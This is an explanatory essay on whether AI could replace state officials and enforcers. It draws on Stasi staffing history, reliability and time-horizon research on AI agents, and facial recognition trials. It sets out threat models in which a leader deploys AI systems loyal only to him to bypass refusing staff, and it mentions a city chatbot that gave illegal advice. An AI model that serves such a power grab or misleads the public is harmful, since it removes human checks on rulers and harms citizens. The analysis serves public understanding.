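# What AI must be able to do to replace police, officials and other agents of the state

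## Why governments depend on officials and enforcers

Governments make decisions, and officials and enforcers carry them out. Police officers make arrests, tax inspectors check returns, border guards examine passports, caseworkers decide who receives a benefit, and clerks keep the files that all of them use. Software already does part of this work. If AI could do most of it, governing would cost less. The relation between rulers and the people they rule might also change, because a ruler who needs staff has to keep them willing to serve.

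Most of the work officials and enforcers do is either coercion or administration. Coercion means making people comply by force or the threat of it. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a comparison of six AI systems used by states from the United States to China, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note that scholars count threats and intimidation as coercion, along with violence. Usually the threat is enough. A driver pays a fine because somebody could eventually come to collect it. But the threat works only if somebody finds out who broke the rule and somebody else can go and enforce it, and a state has to manage both in thousands of places at once.

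Administration means registering people, assessing what they owe or deserve, paying them and granting them permission. Coercion depends on it, because a state cannot tax or conscript people it has no record of. Sania and colleagues cite James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how states centralised information as a precondition for administrative control. Administration needed many people because forms arrive incomplete, applicants write letters to explain themselves, and two cases that look alike on paper turn out to differ. For a long time, only a person could read such a letter and decide what it meant.

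### How many people the Stasi needed

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is the usual example of how much labour close control used to take. Its staff opened mail, eavesdropped on critics of the regime, broke into flats and intimidated dissidents, according to the BStU, the German agency that took over the ministry's files. On 31 October 1989, days before the Berlin Wall opened, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time staff. The historian Jens Gieseke gives that number in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's handbook on the ministry, and used the ministry's own personnel statistics to reconstruct how its staff grew. Western estimates in the 1980s were about 25,000.

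The Stasi also had informants in addition to its full-time staff. Gary Bruce, in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*, edited by Spiekermann (2014), counts 173,000 at the end, so that about 1 in 50 East Germans between the ages of 18 and 80 worked for the Stasi formally or informally. The BStU's figure is 189,000. The difference goes back to a study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs, which raised the older estimate of 174,000 (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008). In a country of roughly 16.4 million, the Stasi had one informant for every 87 inhabitants, including children, by the higher figure, and one full-time employee for every 180. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had only about 7,000 employees before the war for a population more than three times as large. It could rely on people who denounced their neighbours unprompted, though Bruce shows that the Stasi used such tips more than historians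 once thought.

These totals overstate how many people spied. A breakdown of the staff from the mid-1980s, which Gieseke reprints in the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv handbook, puts guards at 22 percent and typing staff at 6.7 percent. Officers doing the core political police work made up 15 percent, or some 13,700 people if the same share held in 1989. Even on a generous definition, only about half the staff had operational duties. The others kept the organisation running. Between 1968 and 1982 the ministry's staff grew by 123 percent, while its personnel department grew by 406 percent. A secret police that replaced some of its officers with automation would therefore also need fewer people to recruit officers, type for them and guard their buildings.

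The Stasi's office in Perleberg, a rural district of some 90,000 people, had 53 full-time employees in 1989, and Bruce finds that 24 of them worked directly on surveillance. These officers ran about 624 informants. In 1987 they held 2,787 meetings with informants, more than seven a day, and received over 5,000 written reports, more than 200 for each officer to read and act on. Many informants contributed little. Across the Stasi, nearly 40 percent either lent their homes for secret meetings or reported only in general terms about the public mood. At least 40 percent of Perleberg's monitoring operations began with opened mail or a tip from a school principal, factory manager or other person in authority who was not a registered informant.

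East Germany's Ministry for State Security eventually had to limit its staff. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered that staff numbers should in principle stop rising. He cited the strained economy, cuts in planned funds and the small number of young people then reaching working age, and added that so large a staff was itself a security risk. Growth slowed from about 4 percent a year to under 2, but did not stop until 1987.

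The Stasi found it harder to recruit willing informants than to recruit enough of them. Bruce describes a teacher who asked to stop informing because of his Christian faith. The officer asked him whether he liked his teaching job, and he kept informing. A boy in the twelfth grade who was forced to inform was so shaken that he told his parents at once, which broke the secrecy that the arrangement depended on. In his 1958 guidelines, Mielke warned that coerced recruitment had damaged the organisation. People could in fact refuse without being punished, but most had no way of knowing this.

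Even with all this labour, the Stasi did not know everything. Gieseke, in his chapter of Spiekermann's volume, calls the idea of total penetration misleading, although the BStU writes of "total surveillance". In the village of Dabel, the Stasi failed for years to discover who had painted hostile graffiti, although a historian later identified 46 informants among the villagers. The regime fell in the autumn of 1989 while its secret police were close to full strength. Gieseke leaves open whether the demonstrators sensed that the security forces had lost the will to use violence or simply took the risk. The Stasi is therefore good evidence that close control needed a great many people, but weaker evidence that those people restrained their rulers.

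### The claim that dependence restrains rulers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators rely on others to stay in power. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants, and the economy needs workers. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, as some have done in the past, workers can strike, and people who learn of a plot can leak it. This spreads power through society, whether or not the constitution does.

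Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could remove this restraint because a leader could replace people with systems that obey only him. Strikes would have little effect if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and the leader would no longer need even the allies who helped him into office. They worry most about the military case, but they also argue that loyal AI systems in civilian government could strengthen surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents, even without robot soldiers. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders the deployment of AI systems throughout the executive branch, demands that they put presidential directives first, and continues despite a media outcry and a series of resignations.

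They do not think such loyalty would arise by itself. They expect pressure for government systems to follow the law and established rules, and much of their argument concerns how leaders might get round that pressure. The scenario therefore requires both a machine that can do an official's job and somebody to install it in the institution and decide whose instructions it follows.

Forethought assumes AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can also control robots able to fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 it described such systems as far beyond the AI of the day, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought them plausible within five or ten years. It estimated that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even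 billions of copies of such a system. It also cited a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1, but added that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at every task.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) raises a similar worry that doesn't depend on anyone plotting. It argues that economies, cultures and states broadly serve human wants partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. Less obviously, these systems also need human labour and thought to keep working, so they cannot neglect people altogether. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' wages has a reason to keep those citizens productive and reasonably content. If it came to be funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits, it would have much less reason to let citizens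 be represented.

In this account, AI improves step by step, without a sudden leap in capability, and firms and governments hand over one job after another because those that hold back lose out to those that do not. The end point is still demanding, since Kulveit and colleagues envisage machines that outcompete people in almost all of society's functions, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship. They acknowledge that the restraint they describe is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. This is also a difficulty for their argument, because there are historical examples of regimes that collapsed when they failed to meet people's basic needs, but none of a state that could do without its people.

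Both works treat two separate restraints as one. The first is scarcity, since people cost money, tire, and are limited in number, as Mielke found in 1983. The second is consent, since people can refuse. Rulers have long worked to weaken the second restraint by choosing their staff carefully. About 81 percent of the Stasi's full-time staff belonged to the ruling party in 1987, as did roughly half of its informants. AI could remove scarcity well before it removed the need for consent. A system that lets ten officers read as much as a thousand could makes surveillance far cheaper, and the ten can still refuse, but a ruler who needs only ten can choose them much more carefully.

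Scarcity is also the restraint that existing technology already weakens. Sania and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustained surveillance. They examine systems including number-plate cameras in the United States and vans with live facial recognition in the United Kingdom. Both are far less capable than the AI in the coup scenario, which would outperform experts at tasks such as planning a military campaign.

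### Terms for judging what AI can replace

Claims about AI and the state are often wrong because they are based on a single accuracy figure or on the idea that "policing" or "tax" is one job. The terms in the table help to avoid these mistakes. The last four rows use the same invented example: of 1,000 travellers at a border, ten carry forged passports, and a scanner raises 20 alerts, eight of them correct.

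| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A whole branch of state work, made up of many tasks | Tax collection |
| Task | One separable piece of a function | Checking a declared salary against the employer's records |
| Frontier model | One of the most capable general AI models available at a given time | A leading laboratory's newest model, drafting a ministry's legal brief |
| Open-weight model | A model whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing consent | A police force runs a copy on its own servers after the developer has objected |
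| Narrow system | Software built for one task | A number-plate reader |
| Absolute capability | Whether a system is good enough for a task, whatever anyone else has | A program sorts benefit forms correctly, and no rival's program changes that |
| Relative capability | How a system compares with the one an opponent has | A forgery detector fails once forgers obtain better software |
| Base rate | The share of a population that really has the trait in question | Ten forged passports among 1,000 travellers, or 1 percent |
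| False positive | An alert about someone or something that lacks the trait | Each of the 12 honest travellers whom the scanner stops |
| False negative | A real case that the system misses | Each of the two travellers who pass with a forged passport |
| Precision | The share of alerts that are correct | Eight alerts out of 20, or 40 percent |

The scanner in this example finds eight of the ten forgeries and judges 986 of the 1,000 travellers correctly. But 12 of the 20 people it stops have done nothing wrong, so somebody still has to question all 20. The labour the scanner saves depends as much on this follow-up work as on its accuracy.

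Whether AI can replace the state's agents depends on which tasks it can do now, how reliably it does them, and whether the work requires frontier models or only dependable, cheap systems. The coup scenario assumes AI that beats the best human experts, but few clerks, guards or inspectors have that level of skill, and their jobs do not require it. The level of AI required also affects who could stop a government from going ahead. If the work needs frontier models, the few companies that build them can refuse to supply them. If open-weight models or narrow systems suffice, as some argue, a government could run them on its own machines without any company's continuing permission.

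## How to judge whether a task can be handed to AI

Every function mixes work that software has done for decades with work that no machine does yet, so it makes sense to judge each step of a function separately. Most dealings between a state and a person involve some version of the same eight steps, shown here for a car left in a bus lane.

| Step | What it involves | A car in a bus lane |
|---|---|---|
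| Collect | Gathering information | A camera photographs the lane |
| Identify | Linking the information to a person or thing | Software reads the number plate and looks up the owner |
| Assess | Working out what happened and which rule applies | A clerk checks whether the driver was making way for an ambulance |
| Decide | Choosing an outcome that has force | The council imposes a fine |
| Notify | Telling the person | A letter goes to the owner |
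| Act physically | Handling objects or using force | A crew tows the car |
| Hear objections | Reconsidering a disputed outcome | The owner writes that she had already sold the car |
| Supervise | Checking that the other steps work | An auditor notices that one camera produces most of the cancelled fines |

Five questions then apply to each step: can a system do it, how often does it fail, what does it cost, does it need a body, and will people try to defeat it? The answers can differ widely within one function. Reading a number plate is cheap and needs no body, but drivers can fit false plates, so a plate reader's capability relative to theirs matters as well as its absolute capability. Towing needs a truck and a crew. Only absolute capability matters for the software that writes the letter, because nobody tries to defeat it. False positives and false negatives need separate failure rates,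 because they usually harm different people.

### How errors add up

Suppose a task has N steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure spoils the result. The task then succeeds with probability p^N. A 50-step task succeeds about 61 percent of the time if each step is 99 percent reliable, and about 95 percent of the time if each step is 99.9 percent reliable.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out a task through many actions), notes that with 99 percent accuracy per step, the chance of finishing a task falls below half at 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, the same formula gives about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times longer. From this relationship, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025)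 draws the optimistic conclusion that a small gain in an already accurate model lets it finish much longer tasks.

Both works treat the formula as a baseline, because real agents sometimes correct their mistakes and one error can make the next more likely. But across 2,518 recorded runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. Recovery therefore depends largely on an outside check, such as a rule that rejects impossible dates or an official who reads the file. The owner who writes to say that she had sold her car is also such a check, but only if she receives the letter, understands it and has somewhere to reply.

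### What time horizons measure

The best-known measure of how long a task AI can manage is the 50 percent time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the task length at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs, and the model is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve of success against human time, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

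This is very fast progress, but a 50 percent success rate is little help in judging whether a system can work unattended. Half the results are wrong, and somebody has to find out which half. Before leaving a system alone, an agency needs to know its horizon at a success rate of 99 percent or higher, which METR does not publish. Measuring that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), found that even at 80 percent, horizons were four to six times shorter than at 50 percent.

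The tasks an AI agent can complete 99 percent of the time may be much shorter than those it can complete half the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent might run the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work. By a rough calculation on that assumption, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take a person about 23 minutes.

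The true figure may be lower. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. An analyst named Hamilton has fitted curves that drop steeply at first and then flatten, so even short tasks carry a noticeable risk. If Hamilton's curves for leading models held at a 27-hour horizon, the 99 percent mark would lie between about 1 and 15 minutes. These are extrapolations well beyond what anyone has measured, and they mainly concern software tasks.

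*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also argues that such curves mix up how risk changes during a task with how tasks differ from one another, and that only repeated runs of the same task can separate the two. METR has data of this kind for GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The distinction matters because an agency can send the kinds of case that always fail to a person once it knows which they are, but has to check everything if failures are unpredictable.

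Much government casework consists of short, separate tasks, so it doesn't require an AI that can complete long ones. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Parking appeals are similar, because a mistake in one does not affect the next. An error rate of 1 percent over a million appeals means 10,000 wrong decisions, which is serious for the people affected, but the other 990,000 decisions stand. The steps of a criminal investigation depend much more on each other, so an early mistake about who owned a phone can misdirect months of work.

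The time a task takes a person is also an uneven guide to how difficult it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Much clerical work probably falls in that range, where the time an official needs is a poor guide to whether AI can do the work. With long tasks, the problem is a lack of measured human times. In January 2026, only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's collection had them, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it enlarged the collection.

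### From test tasks to real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. One reason is that METR's standard tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored that way. Another is that METR times people who are new to the task, like recent hires, and they are slower than experienced employees. METR's November update also included work that calls for judgment. METR's staff found no use for the new AI evaluations that models designed, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

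Results from inside companies are uneven too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its own agents, without human help, completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on the training of new models, but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal figures with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For September 2026, he puts the extrapolated horizon for 80 percent success at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes. He converts scores on a general capability index into horizons, and critics have questioned the choice of index.

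*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its capability index. None of this is government work, and much of it is harder than a clerk's job. But success rates varied so much between tasks in this one company that a tax office can't rely on a success rate from software engineering and has to test the system on its own past cases.

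### How dependable AI agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how agents fail as well as how often. They divided reliability into four parts, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency means getting the same result when the same task is run again. Robustness means coping with a rephrased instruction or a technical fault. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that harm is limited when something goes wrong.

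Researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running every task five times. One set of 165 tasks covered general assistance, such as web research and handling files. Another set simulated an airline's customer service desk, where the agent had to verify identities, follow company policy and issue refunds. The airline set is closer to the work of a government counter, but it had only 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50.

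Over those two years, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Consistency was especially weak. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of results as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over all tasks. A task that the system always completes or always fails scores 1, one it completes half the time scores 0, and one it completes in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Inconsistency is a legal problem for a state as well as a technical one, because two applicants with identical facts should get the same answer. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is somewhat encouraging for governments that hope to use cheap systems.

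The agents generally coped well with technical faults, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded, which is a worrying weakness in a system that has to read letters from the public. Their confidence matched their average success rate better than before. They were less good at telling which answers were wrong, an ability that generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and the most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

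These tests covered ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks. Smugglers and fraudulent claimants look for inputs that make a system fail, so its error rate could be much higher than the tests suggest wherever people have a reason to work against it. Systems can also fail when nobody is attacking them. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice, one of several systems that had seemed capable in internal assessments.

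### How reliable is reliable enough

An error rate means little until somebody puts a price on the errors. A simple formula does this:

cost per case = running cost + (error rate × cost of an error)

In an example with invented numbers, an official costs $40 per case and gets 3 percent of cases wrong, while a machine costs $0.10 per case and gets 8 percent wrong.

| Cost of one error | Official, per case | Machine, per case |
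|---|---|---|
| $100 | $43.00 | $8.10 |
| $798 | $63.94 | $63.94 |
| $5,000 | $190.00 | $400.10 |

The machine saves $39.90 per case but makes five more errors per hundred cases, so it is cheaper overall only if an error costs less than about $800. It would be worth using to sort post, where errors usually cost less than that, but not to decide who loses their home.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, price AI models in a similar way, adding the costs of delay and of declining to answer. On difficult maths questions, they found that models that reason at length were better value once a mistake cost more than one cent. They conclude that anyone automating meaningful work should typically buy the most powerful model available, because errors will probably cost far more than computing. This holds only if the stronger model makes fewer errors on the task. There is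 no reason to pay for a stronger model to read number plates, for example, if a small program already reads them as well as any model can.

The formula's result also depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose that an error costs $5,000, mostly borne by the person wrongly refused or fined. A government that bears the full cost, through compensation, lawsuits or lost votes, should use the machine only if its error rate is below about 3.8 percent. If the government bears a tenth of the cost, the limit rises to 11 percent, and if it bears a hundredth, to 83 percent. A ruler who bears none of it saves money with the machine however often it is wrong. The required reliability therefore depends partly on politics. A court can raise it by ordering compensation, and a government can lower it by abolishing appeals.

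Even a ruler who cares nothing for the public is harmed by some errors. A missed tax evader costs the treasury money, and a missed conspirator may remove the ruler from power. Such a ruler has reason to accept many false positives to avoid a few false negatives, but only up to a point, because punishment deters people only if obeying the rules makes them safer. If a system fines or arrests people almost at random, they have little to gain from complying.

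### Helping officials, replacing most of them, or replacing all of them

AI helps an official when it drafts a letter or summarises a file and the official still handles every case. It replaces most officials when it closes routine cases alone and passes the rest to a smaller staff. It replaces all of them only when no person is needed at any of the eight steps. The same system can be good enough for one of these arrangements and useless for another. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant yet unacceptable when it works alone.

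To replace most officials, a machine mainly has to pick out the cases it is likely to get wrong and refer them to officials. Suppose the machine in the example refers 20 cases in every 100, including six of the eight it would have got wrong. If the officials keep to their 3 percent error rate, the combined error rate is 2.6 percent and the running cost is $8.10 per case, both lower than with officials alone. The officials might do worse than 3 percent, though, because they would now see mainly difficult cases. If the machine picked its 20 cases at random, the combined error rate would be 7 percent.

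If AI replaces all officials, it must also settle the difficult cases, review objections to its own decisions and detect when its performance slips, with no officials to fall back on. A second system could do the checking, but it would help only if it made different mistakes from the first, and two copies of one model are likely to share many mistakes. Some functions would also need robots, for example to tow cars and make arrests.

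## Camera surveillance and identifying known people

Police officers have long memorised photographs of wanted people to look for them in crowds. Live face recognition automatically compares faces with a list far longer than anyone could remember. It automates collecting and identifying, the first two of the eight steps, and leaves the later ones to officers. It can find only people whose photograph the police already hold, so it cannot find an opponent whom nobody has identified.

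### How live face recognition works

Software first finds each face in the video. It then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that describes its features, in such a way that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. Next it compares the template with those of all the photographs on a watchlist and scores each pair for similarity. A common score treats the two lists as vectors, a and b, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

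similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

If the best score passes a threshold, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two pictures and decides whether to speak to the person. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which describes a 2026 trial, adds that an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest and that the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who does not trigger an alert.

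This narrow system cannot tell what a person is doing or why, and it doesn't need a frontier model. In the Australian trial, the cameras were on a van or on a stand beside it, and officers sat in the van with the computers, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide*.

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, measured this effect in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). It used video from 2022 of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras, who each walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff about ten times among the ordinary crowd. The laboratory ran the video through Corsight's software with a watchlist of about 180,000 faces. At a threshold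 of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised people on the list 89 percent of the time and raised seven false alerts. At 45 it recognised them 94 percent of the time but raised 48 false alerts, and at 63 it recognised them 83 percent of the time and raised none.

Police watchlists have far fewer than 180,000 people on them, so the software compares each passer-by with fewer strangers and raises fewer false alerts. The laboratory expects about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with a list of 18,000, and one per 57,000 with a list of 1,800. If the same proportion held for longer lists, a list of 18 million would produce a false alert for roughly one passer-by in six. Naming everybody in a crowd is therefore much harder than finding a few thousand wanted people. A government that wanted to name everybody would need either a stricter threshold for a match, which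 would miss more people, or some other way to narrow down the candidates.

The 89 percent figure also depends on some cooperation from the volunteers. They could wear sunhats and sunglasses, but were told not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. A wanted person who notices the police signs can look down or take another street.

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a different algorithm, NeoFace M40 from the Japanese company NEC. Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) proposes the same algorithm for the force's trial, and notes that the National Physical Laboratory and its American counterpart, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have both benchmarked it. Comparing the two forces' results is therefore a reasonable way to see how similar software performs in different places.

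### What happened on the street

The largest set of results comes from the Metropolitan Police's own annual report, summarised in its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The report covers September 2024 to September 2025, when the force sent camera vans mainly to areas with more crime. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reports that of the 962 people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts and 347 by the force itself.

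The Met then tried cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, with staff watching remotely and officers waiting nearby. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives the number of faces and arrests, and Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports a single false alert. In Western Australia, police used cameras at 43 places between June and October 2026. Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026) reports that British Transport Police, who patrol the railways, spent £320,000 on a London trial that did not lead directly to any arrests.

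| Trial | Faces | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | False share of alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, vans | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.00032% | 0.48% | 962 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras | over 470,000 | – | 1 | about 0.0002% | – | 173 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.08% | 122 |
| London railways | over 500,000 | – | 1 | under 0.0002% | – | 0 |

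Western Australia's police give their error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is nine false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. EconoTimes' *Western Australia Facial Recognition Trial Reports 122 Arrests, Alert Links Unspecified* (2026) divides the same nine by the 292 alerts and gets about 3.1 percent. Both figures are correct, but the first is the risk that the system wrongly flags a passer-by, while the second is the risk that an alert is wrong. The second figure, equivalent to a precision of about 97 percent, is the one that matters to an officer deciding whether to stop someone.

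The false alert rate per face makes almost any system look good, because hardly anyone who walks past is on the list. A camera that never raised an alert would have a rate of zero. The railway trial caught nobody, but it had one of the lowest rates per face in the table.

The share of the Met's alerts that were false fell from seven out of eight in 2020 to 0.56 percent by 2025, according to deployment records cited by South West Londoner. But none of these street figures includes false negatives, the wanted people who walked past unrecognised. Only a test with volunteers, like the National Physical Laboratory's, can measure how often that happens.

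EconoTimes points out that the Western Australian summary does not give the number of arrests, out of 122, that followed directly from an alert. Police in either country might also have found some of the people they arrested without the cameras. The Met reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same period a year earlier, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*. Without figures for a similar area that had no cameras, it is impossible to tell how much of that fall the cameras caused.

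### Why the place and the watchlist matter

Even a very accurate system is of little use where few wanted people pass. Let b be the base rate, here the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, r the share of them that the system recognises, and f the false alert rate for everyone else. Then:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With the National Physical Laboratory's figures for a list of 18,000 (r = 0.89 and f = 1 in 5,700), precision is about 84 percent if one passer-by in 1,000 is on the list. With the same software, it falls to 34 percent at one in 10,000 and to 5 percent at one in 100,000.

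The Metropolitan Police's false alert rate is so low that its precision stays high almost everywhere, but the number of people it finds varies widely. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists every deployment. On 12 February 2026, cameras at Oxford Circus, in the main shopping district, scanned about 41,000 faces and led to two arrests. Two weeks later, cameras in Brixton, in south London, scanned about the same number and led to 12 arrests. The two deployments used the same threshold and watchlists of almost the same length, but the Brixton cameras ran for almost two hours longer.

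Western Australia's results vary in the same way. At the Perth Royal Show, a large agricultural fair, the system scanned 223,749 faces and police made three arrests, or one for every 75,000 faces. In the rest of the trial, police made one arrest for every 9,700 faces. The force had only about 4,000 photographs on its list, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers. The Met's list had about 17,000 to 18,700, which probably helps explain why Western Australia had fewer alerts per face than London.

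A longer list finds more people, but it also creates more false alerts and more work that produces no result. By a count from the Met's record, 21 deployments in January 2026 produced 200 alerts, only two of them false. Of the 200, 112 led to an arrest, 23 to some other outcome and 65 to no action. So even a correct identification can be of no use to the police. Some people are on the list because a court has restricted what they may do, and officers who stop them may find that they are complying with the restrictions. In Western Australia, 146 of the 283 correct alerts were for registered sex offenders, whom officers then spoke to.

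The software will match any photographs it receives. A government could fill the list with protesters, or use cameras to enforce a dress code, as Iran has done on its streets. In London, only policy limits the system to serious offenders. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that a court has upheld the force's policy as compatible with human rights law, but the campaign group Big Brother Watch objects that Parliament has never passed a law specifically for the technology.

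The software saves only a limited amount of labour, because officers still have to make the arrests. It can compare every passer-by with 17,000 photographs, which no officer could do. The January deployments lasted 106 hours in total and produced fewer than two alerts an hour, and officers had to be on hand throughout. There was an arrest every 37 minutes in Croydon and every 67 minutes elsewhere, so a police force can get more from its officers by choosing locations well. Fixed cameras remove the need for a van, but officers still have to be nearby.

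### The dispute over demographic differences

Eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The Met replied that ten cases are a very small sample and that the imbalance is not statistically significant.

Whether this is significant depends on who walked past the cameras. Research by the London politician Zoë Garbett, published by the London Assembly, found that over half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with higher than average black populations. In one of them, Thornton Heath, the share was 40 percent. If 40 percent of the people scanned were black and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people only about once in 80 times. Chance is therefore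 an unlikely explanation, though ten cases are too few to show how large the difference in risk is.

Racial differences in false alerts could come from the watchlist or from the software. A false alert requires a similar face on the list, so a list with many young black men will produce more false alerts for young black men, even if the software treats everyone alike. The National Physical Laboratory's test helps separate these causes, because its list contained roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white people, and of men and women. With the threshold at 40, the software wrongly flagged black women on 10.2 percent of their walks past the cameras and white women on 0.24 percent. The list's composition cannot easily explain a gap that large.

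At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no significant difference and judged the software equitable. But there were only seven false alerts at that setting, all for three people, so the test was unlikely to detect anything but a very large difference. A strict threshold protects people mainly by making false alerts rare for everyone. The laboratory tested Corsight's software, and NEC's may behave differently. The Met says the laboratory's separate tests found NEC's algorithm balanced at the thresholds the force uses.

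How much a false alert harms somebody depends on the officer who responds. The Met says it arrested nobody because of a false alert that year. Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the others for less than five minutes. Shaun Thompson was treated worse after the system misidentified him near London Bridge in February 2024. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. Human review is supposed to catch the system's mistakes, but these officers seem to have trusted the alert more than the documents. Thompson and Big Brother Watch brought the legal challenge that the Met won. Searches of stored images, a different use of face recognition, have led to wrongful arrests.

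### What it would cost to have AI watch every camera

Face recognition can tell police who walked past, but not what they were doing. A general model that accepts images could describe a scene, and so do some of the work of a guard watching a screen. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that processing the video from every surveillance camera in the United States this way would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumes 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the units in which models process text and images) and an open-weight model at $0.10 per million tokens. The calculation is:

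yearly cost = cameras × frames per camera per year × tokens per frame × price per token

One frame every ten seconds is 3.15 million frames per camera per year. Each camera therefore costs about $315 a year, and all of them together cost $31.5 billion. If each guard watched 20 screens and worked 40 hours a week, watching the same cameras around the clock would take 21 million guards.

The result changes in direct proportion to each assumption, so it can easily be ten times higher or a hundred times lower.

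| Change to Patel's assumptions | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| One frame every minute | $5.3 billion |
| 250 tokens per frame | $7.9 billion |
| A better model at $1 per million tokens | $315 billion |
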